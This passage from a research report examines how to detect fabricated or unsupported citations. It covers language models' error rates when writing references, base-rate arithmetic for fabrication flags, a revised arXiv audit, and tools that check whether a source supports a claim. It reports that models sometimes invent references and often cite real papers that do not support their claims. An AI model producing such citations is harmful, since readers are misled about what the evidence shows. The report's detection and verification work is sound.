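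The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. About eight details applied to the average entry, so if errors were independent, the share of entirely correct entries would be roughly 0.836 to the eighth power, or 24%. The real share is about twice as high because errors tend to occur together. When the year was wrong, for instance, the paper's digital identifier was also wrong 91% of the time. Most errors were omissions, and the models invented only 1.8% of the details.

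Accuracy fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the models searched for nearly all of the recent ones. Evidently, a model can find a paper and still copy its details incorrectly.

The remedy was to have the model write its entry and then revise it against the official record. A program called clibib fetches that record, so no language model writes it. The share of correct details rose to 91.5% and the share of perfect entries to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when GPT-5 and Claude had to call clibib themselves while searching.

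The gain in ordinary use is probably smaller. In the better version, the researchers looked up each paper by a web address or identifier from their own data, which a user may not have. They also used clibib to help build the answer key, so the marking favored its records.

Correcting a reference's details can also hide a problem. If a program replaced the false authors and title in the ContrastiveMix reference with the real ones, the entry would be correct, but the survey would cite a paper on document search for a claim about speech.

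### How often is a flag right?

Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 references, of which 40 are fabricated, close to the estimated rate on arXiv. A tool that catches 97% of fabrications will flag about 39 of them. If we assume it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,960 real references, that adds about 199 false alarms. Only 39 of the 238 flags, or 16%, are correct.

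Measured false-alarm rates are higher than 2%. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 with serious problems and 71 sound. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound ones. RefChecker found the most problems, 32 of 33, but also flagged 36 sound references. The table repeats the calculation for several false-alarm rates, assuming the tool catches 97% of the fabrications.

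| Real references wrongly flagged | Source of the figure | Flags per 10,000 references | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | assumed | 238 | 16% |
| 3.3% | CiteTracer, BibTeX files | 370 | 10% |
| 6.8% | CiteTracer, PDF files | 716 | 5% |
| 51% | RefChecker, in Badalova and Mayr's test | 5,089 | 0.8% |

The last row is based on only three documents, so it may be very inaccurate for ordinary papers. But for half of its flags to be right, a tool would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.4% of real references, and all of these tools wrongly flag a much higher share.

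The first tool in the table would still save the editor a lot of work, because looking up the 238 flagged references instead of all 10,000 would find all but one of the fabrications. But rejecting a paper or banning its author because of the flag alone would be unjust, since five flags in six would be wrong.

A flag is stronger evidence where fabrications are more common. At SSRN's estimated rate of 1.9%, nearly half of the first tool's flags would be right. Several flags in one paper are also stronger evidence than a single flag. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that papers with several suspicious references very probably contain real fabrications, because software seldom misreads several entries in a row. İlter found 11 of 13 fabrications in just two papers. But an unusual page layout can make software misread a whole reference list, so an editor should check the original entries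 before treating several flags as independent evidence.

### What else could explain a failed search?

Deciding why a reference can't be traced is an inference to the best explanation (IBE). A failed search does little to show that a language model invented the reference, even though that hypothesis is attractive because it would explain the missing title, the unfamiliar authors and the dead link all at once. The search would also fail if an author had misspelled the title, the databases didn't cover the work, or the software had misread the entry.

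In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the audit using the survey papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and found that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated.

The first audit had flagged 939 citations, but none of them was among the 13 fabrications. A search confirmed that 652 were real works. Another 208 matched no reference and were apparently scraps of tables and captions. In many cases, the software had joined an identifier to the words after it and then reported that the identifier did not work. The first audit had also failed to extract any references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. İlter had chosen from what philosophers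 call a bad lot, because the candidate explanations did not include errors by the software.

The second audit left 326 references that needed closer examination. Each possible explanation predicts something further that a person can check.

| Explanation | What to check | References |
|---|---|---|
| Real work, as cited or under a later title | Another search by title and author finds it | 189 |
| Blog post, report, thesis or similar | The issuing organization or university has it | 79 |
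| Real work that the databases lack | The publisher's or conference's own site lists it | 19 |
| Damaged entry | The original file or page reads differently | 18 |
| Fabricated | No work has this title and these authors, and the parts often belong to different papers | 13 |
| Real work with an altered title or name | The other details lead to one paper | 4 |
| Unresolved | – | 4 |

Only 4% of these references were fabricated, even though simple matching had failed for all of them. The last row serves as the catch-all hypothesis, which an honest checker needs. The verdicts are open to doubt because İlter prepared them with the help of a language model, no second person checked them, and 280 of the 326 were reached without an individual search.

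Neralla and colleagues found that mismatched authors were the best sign of fabrication, but every reference they tested was fabricated. In İlter's audit, 67 references had a title similar to a real work's but listed different authors, and only four of them were fabricated. Fabricated references often have mismatched authors, but when fabrications are rare, most mismatches have another cause.

A checker should also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that never took place. Neralla and colleagues' program scores a reference zero if the database is too busy to respond, so heavy traffic can make a real paper look fabricated.

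*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, uses a rule meant to avoid false accusations. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches by hand find no such work and some detail in the reference is demonstrably false. A volume number that the journal never reached would meet the second condition, but a missing page number would not. The rule will miss some fabrications, which is reasonable when the penalty may be a one-year ban.

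### Does the source support the claim?

The checks so far compare a reference with the record of a publication. They do not involve reading the work or the sentence that cites it, so a real paper with correct details will pass even if it has nothing to do with the claim.

In some kinds of machine-written text, citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim is far more common than inventing one. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers that three models had given in answers to open biomedical questions. A language model rated 37.4% of the papers as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A different judge put the last figure at 10.6%, so the rate depends on the judge.

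Models with web access can still cite sources that do not support their claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which the sources did not support about 30% of the statements made by GPT-4o with web search. It also describes research on the inner workings of a model that searches for its sources. In that research, whether the model added a citation was separate from whether it had taken the statement from the cited passage. A well-formed citation is therefore weak evidence that the model took the claim from that paper.

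Judging whether a paper supports a claim requires a finer scale than yes or no. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses six grades. The cited paper may be unrelated to the claim, discuss the topic but not the claim, or say the opposite. The citing author may misreport a figure, or claim more than the paper does, for example by applying a result in mice to people. The sixth grade is for accurate citations.

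*DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026), one of the best recent methods, gives a language model the claim and the abstract of the cited paper, and asks whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it. If the abstract does not settle it, the method fetches the full paper, selects the two passages closest in meaning to the claim and asks again. It gave the right verdict 86.7% of the time, 4.5 percentage points better than the best model that saw only abstracts, and needed only the abstract in 67% of cases.

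The final test had only 91 claims, so the improvement amounts to about four claims. The contradicted claims were also artificial. A language model had produced them by negating true claims, and real misreporting is usually subtler than that.

Two models also made opposite mistakes when they had only the abstract. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "supports" for 34% of the claims that the abstract left open. Sadeghi and colleagues note that the cautious error does less harm in the first stage, because it only sends the program to the full paper. In the last stage, a model that answers "supports" too readily would approve citations it should flag.

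Other tools start with the full text. *RefVerifier* (2026) gives a model the whole cited paper and asks for a verdict and the relevant passages, which a reader can then check. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a tool that picks up to ten important statements from a manuscript and has a model compare each with the cited paper. The prompt instructs the model to use only that paper, which limits the influence of anything about the paper in its training. All such tools need the full text, which Sadeghi and colleagues could obtain for only 81% of the papers in their data.

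Citations that don't support their claims are more common than citations that don't exist, so the base rate favors these tools over existence checkers. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 citations do not support their claims, close to the rate in *OpenBioRQ*, and that a tool judges 87% of both good and bad citations correctly. It will flag 139 bad citations and 109 good ones, so 56% of its flags will be right. That is more than three times the share for the existence checker with a 2% false-alarm rate, although the support checker makes many more mistakes.

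A support check still cannot replace the others. If a reference has no identifier, Sadeghi and colleagues' program searches by title and accepts a paper whose title is similar enough. Given a chimeric reference, it might find a real paper with a similar title, check the claim against that paper and never report that the cited work does not exist. A cited paper can also support a false claim, because the paper itself may be wrong.
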